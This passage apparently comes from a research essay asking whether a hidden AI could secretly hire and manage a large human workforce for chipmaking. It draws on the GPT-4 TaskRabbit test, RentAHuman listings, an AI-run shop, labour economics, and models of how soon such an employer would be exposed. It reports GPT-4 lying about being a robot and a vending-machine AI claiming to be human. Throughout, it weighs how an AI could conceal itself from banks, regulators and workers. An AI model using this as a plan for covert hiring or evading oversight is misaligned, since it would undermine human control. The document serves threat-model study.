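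Progress since the Reuters report looks slow. China makes only about five older, deep-ultraviolet lithography machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Even the leading Chinese machine of that type uses Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, a senior Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026), but the prototype had still not made a working chip, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

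A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source that autumn. It produces about 15 watts, while a commercial machine needs roughly 500. The gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to measure its light at the source while ASML measures it after losses further along, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao expects to need another three to five years before it can sell the light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine.

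ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China went from prototype to chips by 2030, it would have taken five years, which would be strong evidence that hiring experts and copying an existing design can save a great deal of time. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks a single demonstration is possible but high-volume production within a decade is unlikely. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he points out that Nikon and Canon, which used to dominate lithography, never mastered EUV.

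### What high pay can buy

ASML is competing to keep its staff. In July 2026, it offered employees up to €20,000 in shares if they stayed from 2027 to 2030, according to TechNews' *ASML 重金留住 AI 人才 員工最高可領 2 萬歐元股票* (2026). China's starting bonuses go up to about 30 times that amount.

An AI with a large company's income could match the Chinese offers. A hundred recruits at $700,000 each would cost $70 million, less than a third of what one EUV machine costs. Paying the same to all of ASML's more than 44,000 employees would cost about $31 billion, less than half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in late 2026. Those hires would still not include the people at Zeiss who make the mirrors, or anyone at ASML's thousands of other suppliers.

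High pay is much more useful for keeping a working team together than for building a new one. Most of the people an AI would need are already doing the job, with the right tools and with colleagues who know what they don't. If they stayed, the AI could let them carry on working and use its instructions to train replacements one at a time, roughly as TSMC does with apprentices and experienced staff.

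AI direction could then reduce the number of experts a plant needs, even if it couldn't replace all of them. Suppose a chip plant with 2,000 workers needs half of them to be experienced, roughly the share of the Arizona plant's early staff who came from Taiwan. If AI guidance let one experienced worker support nine beginners, the plant would need 200 experts instead of 1,000. The nine-to-one ratio is a guess, and finding the real one would take trials in working plants. The AI would have fewer experts to recruit and pay well, but losing any one of them would do more harm.

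## What has happened when AI systems hired people?

To train beginners or win over experts, an AI would first have to recruit them. AI systems have already hired people for small jobs, and in 2026 one managed a shop's staff for several months. These cases show how readily people apply to work for an AI and what goes wrong once they are hired, though the work was little like running a power station.

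### The TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside researchers from the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website where people offer to do odd jobs. Their team later became METR. The test became famous because GPT-4 lied to the worker. The transcript in METR's *The TaskRabbit example* also shows how much human help the model had.

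The researchers assigned GPT-4 to get an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Opening an account required solving such a puzzle, and GPT-4 couldn't process images, so the researchers told it to hire a person to open the account. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. They hadn't yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out GPT-4's instructions for clicking and typing and described the resulting pages to it in text.

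GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker from the site's list. The worker opened the account about 15 minutes after they began chatting. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another puzzle and planned to hand it to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher deleted that plan and added a reminder that the worker could solve puzzles.

The worker solved that puzzle, and the site produced another. Nearly an hour into the conversation, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker sent the next answer, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip before using it. By then the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

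GPT-4 could write an advertisement and hold a short conversation with the person who answered it, but it failed at the task even with someone operating the browser and correcting its plan. Newer models are far better at using a browser, so the failure is weak evidence of what an AI could do now. We can learn more from the worker, who took a job from a stranger within minutes and kept going after becoming suspicious.

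### How RentAHuman works

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, launched RentAHuman in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents hire people. An agent is an AI model that can use other software to carry out a task. Agents can connect to the site through an API, which lets any program send requests to the site, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. People can also post jobs on the website.

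An agent on RentAHuman can search workers' profiles by skill, location and hourly rate, and book someone directly. It can also post a listing with a description, a price per worker and the number of openings, then choose among the applicants. The listing states what proof the worker must send, such as a photo or a link. The site is supposed to hold the money in escrow until the worker finishes. At launch, workers received stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

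Workers signed up much faster than employers. Soon after launch, the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Within two weeks, it claimed 539,000 workers. The total was 776,000 by July, when a legal commentator signed up "mostly out of curiosity" and described the experience in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In December, the home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. These figures all come from the company and suggest that growth had nearly stopped by the second half of the year. They are also weak evidence of how many people would turn up for a shift, since filling in a profile doesn't commit anyone to work.

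The first jobs on RentAHuman included holding a sign about having been paid by an AI ($100), supplying photos that an AI might find fascinating or confusing ($5), and collecting a package from a post office. Holding signs in public became the site's standard job, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*. By December, the site was also advertising jobs inspecting storefronts, comparing designs and collecting data.

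### Many applicants, few hires

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the site's first two weeks by downloading every listing that was publicly visible on February 20. The 303 listings had places for 12,049 workers, because one listing can have hundreds of places. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than nine in ten listings allowed remote work.

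Plenty of people applied. The paper gives a total of 50,953 applications, although its breakdown by posting channel adds up to only 29,953. Very few of the applicants got work. The text describes 295 of the 303 listings as filled or partially filled, but the paper's own status table has only 85 listings in the assigned, partially filled and completed categories combined. The 295 must be places, because the text goes on to attribute 194 of them to just nine listings. On that reading, requesters filled 2.4 percent of the places, and there were between 100 and 175 applications for each place they filled. (Another table has a fill rate of 0.8 percent, which would be fewer than 100 places.)

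Of the 37 listings marked completed, 35 had no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters get what they want during the application stage and then close the listing without paying. For one job, one of the two researchers followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as asked, but the requester neither accepted the application nor paid. A single attempt can't show how common this is, and some of the 35 requesters may only have been trying out the site.

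Reece Rogers, a journalist at WIRED, had a similar experience. He offered his services for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and heard nothing back. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Finally, he agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and when he arrived, the flyers weren't ready. He earned nothing in two days, and every job he found was meant to advertise an AI start-up.

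The fill rate was low because too few employers followed through, even though plenty of workers were willing. This is mildly good news for an AI that wants to hire people, since a serious employer with money would have had many applicants to choose from. Some applicants were also willing to do dubious work. One listing that asked people to open new email accounts for somebody else, a common preparation for fraud, drew 87 applications.

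### Who was doing the hiring?

RentAHuman records how each listing reached the site. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP channels, which Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic, account for 32.7 percent of the listings.

Autonomous AIs may have posted more or fewer jobs than the 99 programmatic listings. A person can write a short script that posts jobs through the API without any AI being involved. A post through MCP probably does involve an AI model, but a person may have told it exactly what to ask for. The count would also miss an AI that posted by controlling a web browser, because it would look like an ordinary visitor. The site's own label for requesters doesn't help, because it was "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones.

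Some accounts were almost certainly automated. One that used the display names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system posted jobs that involved phoning a public library, confirming its opening hours and submitting the answer to a web address. In at least one case the address was 127.0.0.1, which would have sent the answer back to the worker's own computer. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably take this as a sign that software was posting the jobs. It also suggests that nobody had checked whether the instructions worked.

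Automated posting is still weak evidence that an AI is pursuing its own aims. The JURIST commentary describes the typical agent as working for a company or developer who connected it to the site. An MCP account called "Clawdia" posted a request for somebody to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. An AI may well have arranged this, but presumably on behalf of a person who wanted the drink.

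### What the listings demanded

By the end of May, more of the jobs involved going somewhere or handling something. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a rival, Human Pages. A third site, GoHireHumans, had no jobs. More than half of the listings, 531, were already marked as cancelled. After YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything, 779 listings remained, of which 48.5 percent asked for physical action.

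Two people read each listing and scored it from 0 to 5 by how much workers had to prove or reveal, and a third settled disagreements. A photo of the finished work counted as 2, a video as 3, and proof of identity or repeated checks as 4. A listing could gain extra points, up to 5, by asking for several kinds of evidence, combining physical action with proof, or making workers post publicly or use their own accounts. Of the listings, 56.2 percent scored 4 or 5.

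The study covers only listings, so it can't show whether anyone took these jobs, did them well or got paid. It does show that many requesters wanted a lot of evidence from people they had never met, even for small tasks. An employer with no body would have the same reason to ask for it.

The site labeled some requesters as agents or bots, and their listings asked for physical action more often:

| Requirement | All 779 listings | Agent or bot label (72) | Human label (676) |
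|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

This pattern is what we would expect if AIs were hiring people for jobs the AIs can't do, but the comparison is fragile. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and half of the listings were under the same name. When those are excluded, repeated checks were less common among agents than among humans. Nobody verified the labels, and they are no better than the posting channel as evidence of whether an AI was acting on its own. YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a later study to test.

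### A shop with an AI manager

Most of these jobs were one-off errands, but a workforce needs ongoing management. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, has had an AI do this at Andon Market, a shop that opened in April 2026. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and a payment card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock (books, candles, greeting cards and food) and directed two employees, later three, through Slack.

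After four months, Luna had proved an unusually lenient boss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report and Andon Labs' own study, reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. It offered one employee an advance on her pay through Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account. It also posted an employee's salary where colleagues could see it and messaged people late at night.

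Luna eventually fired a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had written an attendance policy but had forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. Kaia Rivera, who unlocks the shop each morning, told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgets things. She didn't think an AI boss could manage without any humans around.

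The shop had lost $62,000 by then. The founders plan to keep the experiment going for the full lease, but at that rate the remaining $38,000 would last less than three months, so they would have to add money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a summary of a September SFGATE report, reports no customers and fast losses in its headline. Andon Labs' earlier trial, a vending machine in Anthropic's office, also lost money at first. Its AI manager claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and Anthropic's staff talked it into steep discounts.

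Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. The founders say they want to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. Both could be true, and a company looking for publicity would have had little reason to invent a manager this bad. The losses are hard to interpret because a new gift shop with that rent might also lose money under a human manager. The staffing problems are more informative, because Luna had only three people to manage and researchers were reading its messages, yet it still couldn't reliably keep the shop open.

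### Why errands say little about a chip plant

The newsletter reader was right that an AI could hire people in cities it would never visit, at least for errands. An AI with a payment card and an account can find somebody to collect a package, often for less than $25, and the worker may never learn who wanted it. An AI could also go through a staffing agency or a contractor that already has trained people instead of using RentAHuman, so the small amount of work on that one new website doesn't limit who it could hire.

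The amount of work was small, though. The 295 places that Mehta and Deshkumar found would add up to 590 hours over about two weeks if each took two hours, which is a generous estimate because many were social media tasks that take a minute. Those 590 hours are the work of seven full-time employees, whereas one of TSMC's Arizona plants has about 2,000 employees.

A chip plant also needs workers who are harder to replace. The agent can repost a sign-holding job the next day and lose little by the delay, but if the only technician who knows how to restart a plant's water system doesn't turn up, production may stop, and an online marketplace is unlikely to have a replacement. TSMC's apprentices learn from coworkers and get to know particular machines, which an employer can't arrange by hiring a new stranger for each repair.

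Errands are also unusually easy to check. A photo can show that somebody stood at a crossing with a sign, but a photo of a vacuum pump doesn't show whether the technician fitted the seal properly. A fault may appear weeks later, after other people have worked on the machine. An AI would need other ways to check such work. It could learn little from the listings that demanded the most proof, because nobody knows how well those demands worked even for errands.

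Andon Market is more like a chip plant than an errand is, because the same people come back every day and depend on one another. Some of Luna's mistakes look fixable. Better software could help it reliably remember its own rules and stop it from approving time off when nobody else can open the shop. But closing for a day lost the shop only a day's sales, and the employees could correct Luna because everyone understands how a gift shop works. They also knew that their boss was an AI. The TaskRabbit worker didn't know the client was an AI but took less than an hour to ask, and a chip plant's staff would have years to do the same.

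## Could an AI employer get reliable work from people it cannot meet?

An AI that can't tell from a photo whether a technician has repaired a pump properly faces the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a hired person (the agent) to serve the aims of an employer (the principal) who can't see everything the person does. Every employer has this problem, and economists worked out much of what it costs long before anyone worried about AI employers. Their models also apply to an AI, though with different numbers.

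### Hidden effort, hidden skill and missing clauses

Often an employer can see the result of the work but not the effort behind it. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, uses the example of a machine repairer. The harder the repairer works, the longer the machine runs on average before it breaks down, but luck matters too. If the owner could see the effort, the best deal would be a fixed wage for an agreed amount of effort. Because the owner can't, some of the pay has to depend on how long the machine runs, and the repairer may lose money through bad luck. Most people want compensation for this risk, so the owner settles for less effort. In Holmström's worked example, the repairer works half as hard as under the fixed wage, and the machine runs half as long between breakdowns.

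Better information reduces the loss. If the machine can also fail because of a part the repairer doesn't look after, an owner who can tell which part failed can motivate the repairer for less money. Holmström proved that any additional information about the worker's effort, however unreliable, can make both sides better off, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. This result favors an AI, which could read every instrument in a plant and compare each failure with thousands of earlier ones. But the worker in Holmström's model chooses only how hard to work and can't tamper with the instruments.

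An AI employer may also struggle to judge a worker's skill remotely. It could test over a video call whether an applicant knows how a vacuum pump works, but finding out whether the applicant can repair one takes a pump, tools and preferably an experienced mechanic in the room. Not knowing how skilled a worker is also makes their effort harder to judge. If a repair fails, the AI may not be able to tell whether the worker was lazy, incompetent or unlucky, and so whether to give a warning, provide more training or do nothing.

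Finally, nobody can write a contract that covers everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, describe a publisher who hires a printer to print a fixed number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one and can charge more for it. Grossman and Hart call the power to decide whatever the contract leaves out a residual right of control, and they define owning something as holding these rights over it.

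Since an AI can't own property, these rights would belong to whoever owned its buildings and servers on its behalf. If a fuel shortage forced a choice that no contract covered, the AI would have to rely on the owner's goodwill or pay whatever the owner asked.

### The wage that makes a job worth keeping

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how much an employer must pay to stop people from shirking, which means taking the wage without doing the job properly. In their model, the employer's only punishment is dismissal. Dismissal doesn't hurt a worker who can walk straight into an equally good job, so the employer has to make the job worth keeping. The model uses these quantities:

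- w is the yearly wage.
- e is what it costs the worker to do the job properly for a year, in dollars. It covers the effort and the tedium.
- q is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers. At q = 1, a constant shirker lasts one year on average. At q = 0.1, a shirker lasts ten.
- b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, such as a closure or a move to another city. At b = 0.1, an honest worker's job lasts ten years on average.
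- r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future. At r = 0.05, a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents now.
- V is the value of being out of the job, including everything the worker could expect to earn afterwards. Multiplying it by r turns it into a yearly income, rV.

Let J be the value of the job to someone who does it properly. Shirking saves the worker e a year, but at rate q it costs them the difference between having the job and not having it. The worker will therefore do the job properly only if

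q(J − V) ≥ e

which means that J − V must be at least e/q. The value of the job also depends on the wage:

rJ = w − e − b(J − V)

The left side is the yearly return on having the job. The right side is the wage, minus the cost of the effort, minus the expected loss from the job ending. Subtracting rV from both sides and rearranging gives

w = rV + e + (r + b)(J − V)

Putting in the smallest value of J − V that prevents shirking, e/q, gives Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition:

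w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q

Suppose, using invented numbers, that e is $20,000, r is 0.05 and b is 0.1. If the employer takes a year on average to catch a shirker, the wage must exceed rV by $23,000, of which $20,000 pays for the effort and $3,000 makes dismissal a threat. If it takes ten years on average, the $3,000 rises to $30,000, and the wage must exceed rV by $50,000.

The premium is added to a base, rV. That base would also be high for the people an AI most needs, because a dismissed electrician or chip technician can quickly find another good job while workers in those trades are scarce.

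### When workers expect the job to end

If workers know or suspect that the authorities might shut their employer down, they won't expect to keep their jobs for ten years. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that workers who expect to lose a job anyway have less to lose by shirking, so the employer must pay them a larger premium. If they expect the jobs to last six months (b = 2), the premium with q = 1 rises from $23,000 to $61,000.

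The same formula gives the premium for other combinations:

| Average time to catch a shirker | Job expected to last ten years (b = 0.1) | Job expected to last six months (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years (q = 0.1) | $50,000 | $430,000 |
| One year (q = 1) | $23,000 | $61,000 |
| One month (q = 12) | $20,250 | about $23,400 |

For a crew of 1,000, raising each worker's annual pay from $23,000 to $61,000 would add $38 million a year to the wage bill, which is little for an AI with a large company's income. For 10 million workers, it would add $380 billion a year.

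An employer that catches shirkers within a month (bottom row) hardly has to pay more when the jobs are short, because nobody can shirk for long. So an AI could make up for an uncertain future by monitoring closely, if it could monitor that well.

Workers who don't know that an AI employs them have no reason to fear that it will be discovered, so secrecy would keep b low. But b could still rise if the AI hired people only until robots could replace them. An AI that halved its workforce every year would have a b of about 0.7 from the layoffs alone. Once workers noticed the pattern, the premium at q = 1 would be $35,000.

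Employers can also spend less on keeping workers loyal by delaying some of their pay, as ASML did when it offered shares to employees who stayed until 2030. Such an offer is worth little to people who expect a court to freeze the employer's accounts before then. The economists Akerlof and Katz found that, even if workers expect to receive the delayed pay, in several simplified cases it costs a firm less to pay a wage premium than to accept shirking early in the contract.

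A stricter method is to have workers put down a deposit that they lose if they shirk. Many couldn't afford one, and the employer would be tempted to accuse honest workers and keep the money. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a firm's reputation partly restrains it from such cheating, but an AI hiding behind intermediaries has no reputation of its own to lose.

An AI could pay within minutes of each completed job, so workers wouldn't have to trust its promises. But it would then have no payment to withhold if it found a fault a month later.

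### Why a chip plant punishes small failures

How much an employer should pay for reliable work depends on how much damage unreliable work does. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled products that one mistake can ruin. He named the theory after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. If production takes n tasks, and p₁ is the chance that someone does the first task correctly, p₂ the second and so on, then expected output is proportional to

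p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a chip takes 1,000 steps to make, and any mistake ruins it. If each step goes right 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the chips will work. At 99.9 percent, which would be excellent accuracy for a worker in most jobs, only 37 percent will.

This illustration simplifies a real fab, where machines carry out most of the steps, some mistakes spoil only a few of the chips on a wafer, and inspectors find others in time to redo the step. If inspectors caught and corrected nine mistakes out of ten, 99.9 percent reliability would again give 90 percent working chips. The general point still holds, because somebody has to maintain the machines and the inspection equipment, and small lapses in that work can affect every wafer that passes through.

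An AI could also accept the losses and start more wafers. In the example, it would need about two and a half times as many to get the same number of working chips. It would then also need more materials, electricity and machine time, and more people to provide them. In Kremer's model, a firm can repeat the whole process as often as it likes, but it can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones within a single production run.

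A skilled person adds more to a team that seldom makes mistakes, because less of that person's work goes to waste. In Kremer's model, firms with skilled workers therefore offer the highest wages to other skilled workers, and people of similar skill end up in the same firms. An AI that couldn't judge skill would find it hard to assemble such a team. If production happens in stages, the model assigns the best workers to the last stages, because a mistake on a nearly finished product wastes everything that went into it. To do the same, the AI would have to find out who its best workers were.

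### Carelessness and sabotage

Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another. That is reasonable for carelessness, and this independence is why spare equipment helps. If a data center has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the whole job, and careless maintenance puts each out of order on one day in 100, both will be out of order on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

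A saboteur can choose when and where to act, may have help, and can disable both cooling pumps on the same afternoon. So an AI that had planned for ordinary human error could still be badly unprepared for a few hostile workers.

Higher pay doesn't work as well against sabotage either. The worker in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model shirks to save effort and has nothing against the employer. A worker who wanted the employer to fail might take the $61,000 premium until a good opportunity for sabotage came along. High pay could still help by attracting more applicants, but the AI would have to pick out the loyal ones.

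Sabotage can also look like carelessness. If a technician does 1,000 jobs a year and gets 99.9 percent right, one mistake a year is normal. An AI comparing error rates wouldn't notice if the technician made that one mistake on purpose, on the most important machine in the plant.

### What an AI could check

An AI would have some advantages as a supervisor. A human manager with 20 workers can watch only one or two of them at a time, while an AI could run a separate copy for each worker. It could compare a mechanic's account of a pump repair with the pump's vibration and power use, or send a second mechanic who hadn't seen the first one's report to inspect the work. Where faults show up quickly, this supervision might catch a shirker in about a month, as in the bottom row of the table.

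Monitoring employees isn't enough to get reliable work from them. Luna, the AI that managed the San Francisco shop, told its employees not to worry when they kept arriving late.

An AI also has to watch workers through equipment that people install, clean and repair. A worker can point a camera at the wrong bolt, claim the picture froze, or write down a reading without taking it. The AI can detect some of this by comparing sources, but not if the same workers maintain all of them. It could hire supervisors, but at one for every 20 workers (an invented ratio), a workforce of 10 million would need 500,000 of them. The supervisors would have the same reasons to shirk as everyone else, and they could collude with the workers they were checking.

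An AI in hiding can do little to punish a worker it catches cheating. Holmström notes that even very rare inspections can be enough to deter misconduct if they show exactly what the worker did and the penalty is high enough. An ordinary employer can dismiss a thief, call the police and sue for the money. An AI avoiding attention could stop paying and ask for the keys back, but it would probably not want a court to investigate who owned the stolen equipment.

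### Workers and the tracking system at Amazon

The monitoring in Amazon's warehouses is fairly close to what an AI would need. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying how workers there deal with algorithmic management, in which software takes over part of a manager's job. They interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 American states and read thousands of posts in online communities.

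Nearly everything in the warehouse has a barcode, including the goods, the shelves and the workers' badges. The system times the gap between scans and calculates how many items each person handles an hour. People who collect items from the shelves typically have to manage over 200 an hour when they start, and 420 in the busiest seasons. A gap of a few minutes counts as "time off task", which the worker may have to explain to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of it meant immediate dismissal.

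Cheon and Erickson don't measure how much this tracking adds to output. Amazon built its warehouses around it, so the company presumably thinks it adds a lot, and workers described speeding up to make up for time lost to breaks. That is decent evidence that tracking makes people work faster, but it doesn't show how much faster, or whether tracking makes them more careful.

The workers had also found many ways to get around the system:

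- One printed copies of the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them in one place, without walking to each shelf.
- Another had to shelve ten identical books. He scanned one of them ten times and then put all ten away together.
- Some logged out for five minutes when the system gave them a slow route, so that it would pass the route to somebody else.
- Friends scanned items for each other during unofficial breaks.
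- Some people clocked in from elsewhere by faking their phone's location.

Not all of these tricks harmed Amazon. The person with the ten books did put them on the shelf, and if he had counted correctly, the only error was in his recorded speed. Cheon and Erickson think most of the tricks are compatible with what management wants, because people use them to keep up their rates. They compare the tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw factory workers play to beat their quotas. Those games made dull work bearable and increased production.

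An AI that relied on such data would have more trouble, because it would be comparing workers by speeds that partly reflected who knew the best tricks. A false record could also do far more damage in a chip plant than in a warehouse, where a miscount of books may delay a customer's parcel. A technician who scans ten valves after inspecting one leaves nine unchecked.

The system also couldn't track people who restocked packing stations or cleared away empty containers, so managers entered their hours by hand. It made mistakes too, such as recording one woman as on a break while she was working. Workers had to explain such errors to a manager, and some said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. So even in a building designed for tracking, Amazon needed people on site to find out what the numbers meant. According to one worker, managers also edited the records to hide hours that would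 have made their own performance look bad. An AI that depended on human supervisors would have to watch for such edits.

The study relied on sixteen volunteers from online communities, so it can't show how common the tricks are. Cheon and Erickson did part of their fieldwork in 2022, and Amazon may have stopped some of the tricks since then. An AI with cameras would also catch things that a barcode scanner misses, and would probably notice somebody scanning the same book ten times.

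An AI employer could find it harder to get skilled people to accept the monitoring. Earlier research that Cheon and Erickson discuss found that this kind of tracking works especially well on people who aren't used to stable employment and have few other options. Grid technicians and chip engineers have many other options. YeckehZaare cites studies of gig workers that found that people under more monitoring trusted the platform less, and that some workers avoid jobs that require tracking. So an AI may have to either monitor its technicians less closely or pay them more to accept the monitoring.

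### How ordinary firms manage

TSMC runs several chip plants even though its managers can't watch everything their technicians do. Firms deal with the principal-agent problem every day, so an AI might be able to deal with it too.

But firms don't rely on wages and monitoring alone. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view in which employees have several tasks and firms make extensive use of incentives other than money. The law protects both sides, since a firm can prosecute a thief and a worker can sue for unpaid wages. Because firms will want to hire again, they keep many promises that aren't in the contract. Workers care about their careers, and a technician fired for carelessness may have trouble getting hired at another plant. Colleagues show newcomers how to do the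 job and notice when somebody does it badly.

Shapiro and Stiglitz recognized that such things can replace part of the wage premium. They add that losing a job can mean moving house or giving up skills that are useful in only one plant. They expected their mechanism to matter most in lower-paid, less skilled manual jobs, where employers give less weight to a person's record. An established chip company may therefore need to pay its engineers a smaller premium than the formula suggests. An AI hiring through an unknown company would benefit less, since a reference from that company wouldn't do much for anyone's career.

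An AI that bought from TSMC or an electric utility could leave supervising workers to the company, whose technicians would work carefully for the same reasons they do now. This is probably the best way for an AI to get reliable work from people it can't meet, but it would get only the reliability that the company offers all its customers.

The arrangement would also work only until it was discovered. The courts that had enforced the AI's contracts could then freeze its money. Managers who had kept their promises to a good customer might gain more respect by breaking them, and refusing the work might help a technician's career. The AI would have to replace contract enforcement, reputation and career incentives with pay and monitoring, just when workers had the most reason to think their jobs were about to end.

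An AI that had openly taken control of a government would be in a better position, because it could prosecute thieves, license electricians and make pension promises that people might believe. But it would need judges, police officers and inspectors to do this, and it would have to get reliable work from them too.

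## How soon would someone report the employer?

An AI could keep hiring people in secret only until somebody able to stop it found out. The workers are the obvious people to report it, but many of them might know very little about their employer.

### What a worker would have to know

A worker might discover that the employer is an AI, that some of the work is illegal, or that the work serves a hostile plan. Having an AI employer is barely worth reporting any more. Andon Labs told its shop staff in San Francisco that their boss was an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI is hiring them. Someone who told the police that an AI had paid for an errand would probably hear that this is legal.

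Illegal work is easier to report because the police have a crime to investigate. But most work in the industrial base is legal and looks the same whoever benefits from it, so only someone who knew about the plan could tell the authorities what the work was for.

The danger of a leak therefore depends on how many people know enough to report the employer, which could be far fewer than the whole workforce. In a workforce of 10 million, if one in 1,000 workers knew about the plan, 10,000 people would know.

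The unwitting workers could still notice something odd, such as a company with no customers or a director nobody has ever met. Suppose one in 100,000 of them worked out the truth each year. In a workforce of 10 million, that would be 100 people a year. Even if nine in ten of them said nothing, the authorities would get ten reports. (These rates are invented, but they show why a very large workforce is hard to keep in the dark.)

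### Who else might notice

Many people outside the workforce would see part of the operation:

- Banks have to check who owns a company and report suspicious payments.
- Tax offices receive wage records, which may not match the people named in them.
- Makers of advanced chips and large transformers want to know who is buying and where the equipment will go.
- Insurers inspect buildings and ask who is responsible for them.
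- Grid operators know where the large loads are. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes.
- Cloud providers can see how much computing a customer uses and can investigate accounts that seem to break the rules.
- Rival AI systems may screen payments, contracts or job advertisements for any of these organizations. They could also report an AI that asked them for help, though they might cooperate with it instead.

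Hiring websites could screen listings more than they do now. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and tried them on the 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one of them wrongly. The site had no such screening at the time.

Even if each of these outsiders had only a small chance of uncovering the employer, the chance that at least one would do so could still be high. If ten of them each had an independent 5 percent chance per year, the chance that at least one would succeed within five years is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The chances wouldn't be independent, since a company that satisfied one bank would find it easier to satisfy the next. But an AI that bought everything as an ordinary customer, and so had hardly any informed workers, would still have to get past most of these people.

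### Grimes's leak model

The best-known attempt to estimate how long a group can keep a secret comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, were even possible. His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

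L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance per year of leaking it, on purpose or by accident. Grimes assumes that a single leak exposes the secret, and he leaves out detection by outsiders.

To estimate p, he used three secrets that did come out:

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
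| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out. For PRISM this means that 6φ = ln 2, so φ is about 0.116, and solving for p gives the figure in the table. He used this value of p, the lowest, to favor the conspirators. With that value, a group that has to stay below a 5 percent chance of exposure for ten years can have at most 1,257 members.

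The next table applies the same value to an AI employer. The "simple count" columns use an ordinary Poisson model, in which the expected number of leaks per year is Np and the chance of at least one leak in t years is 1 − e^(−Npt).

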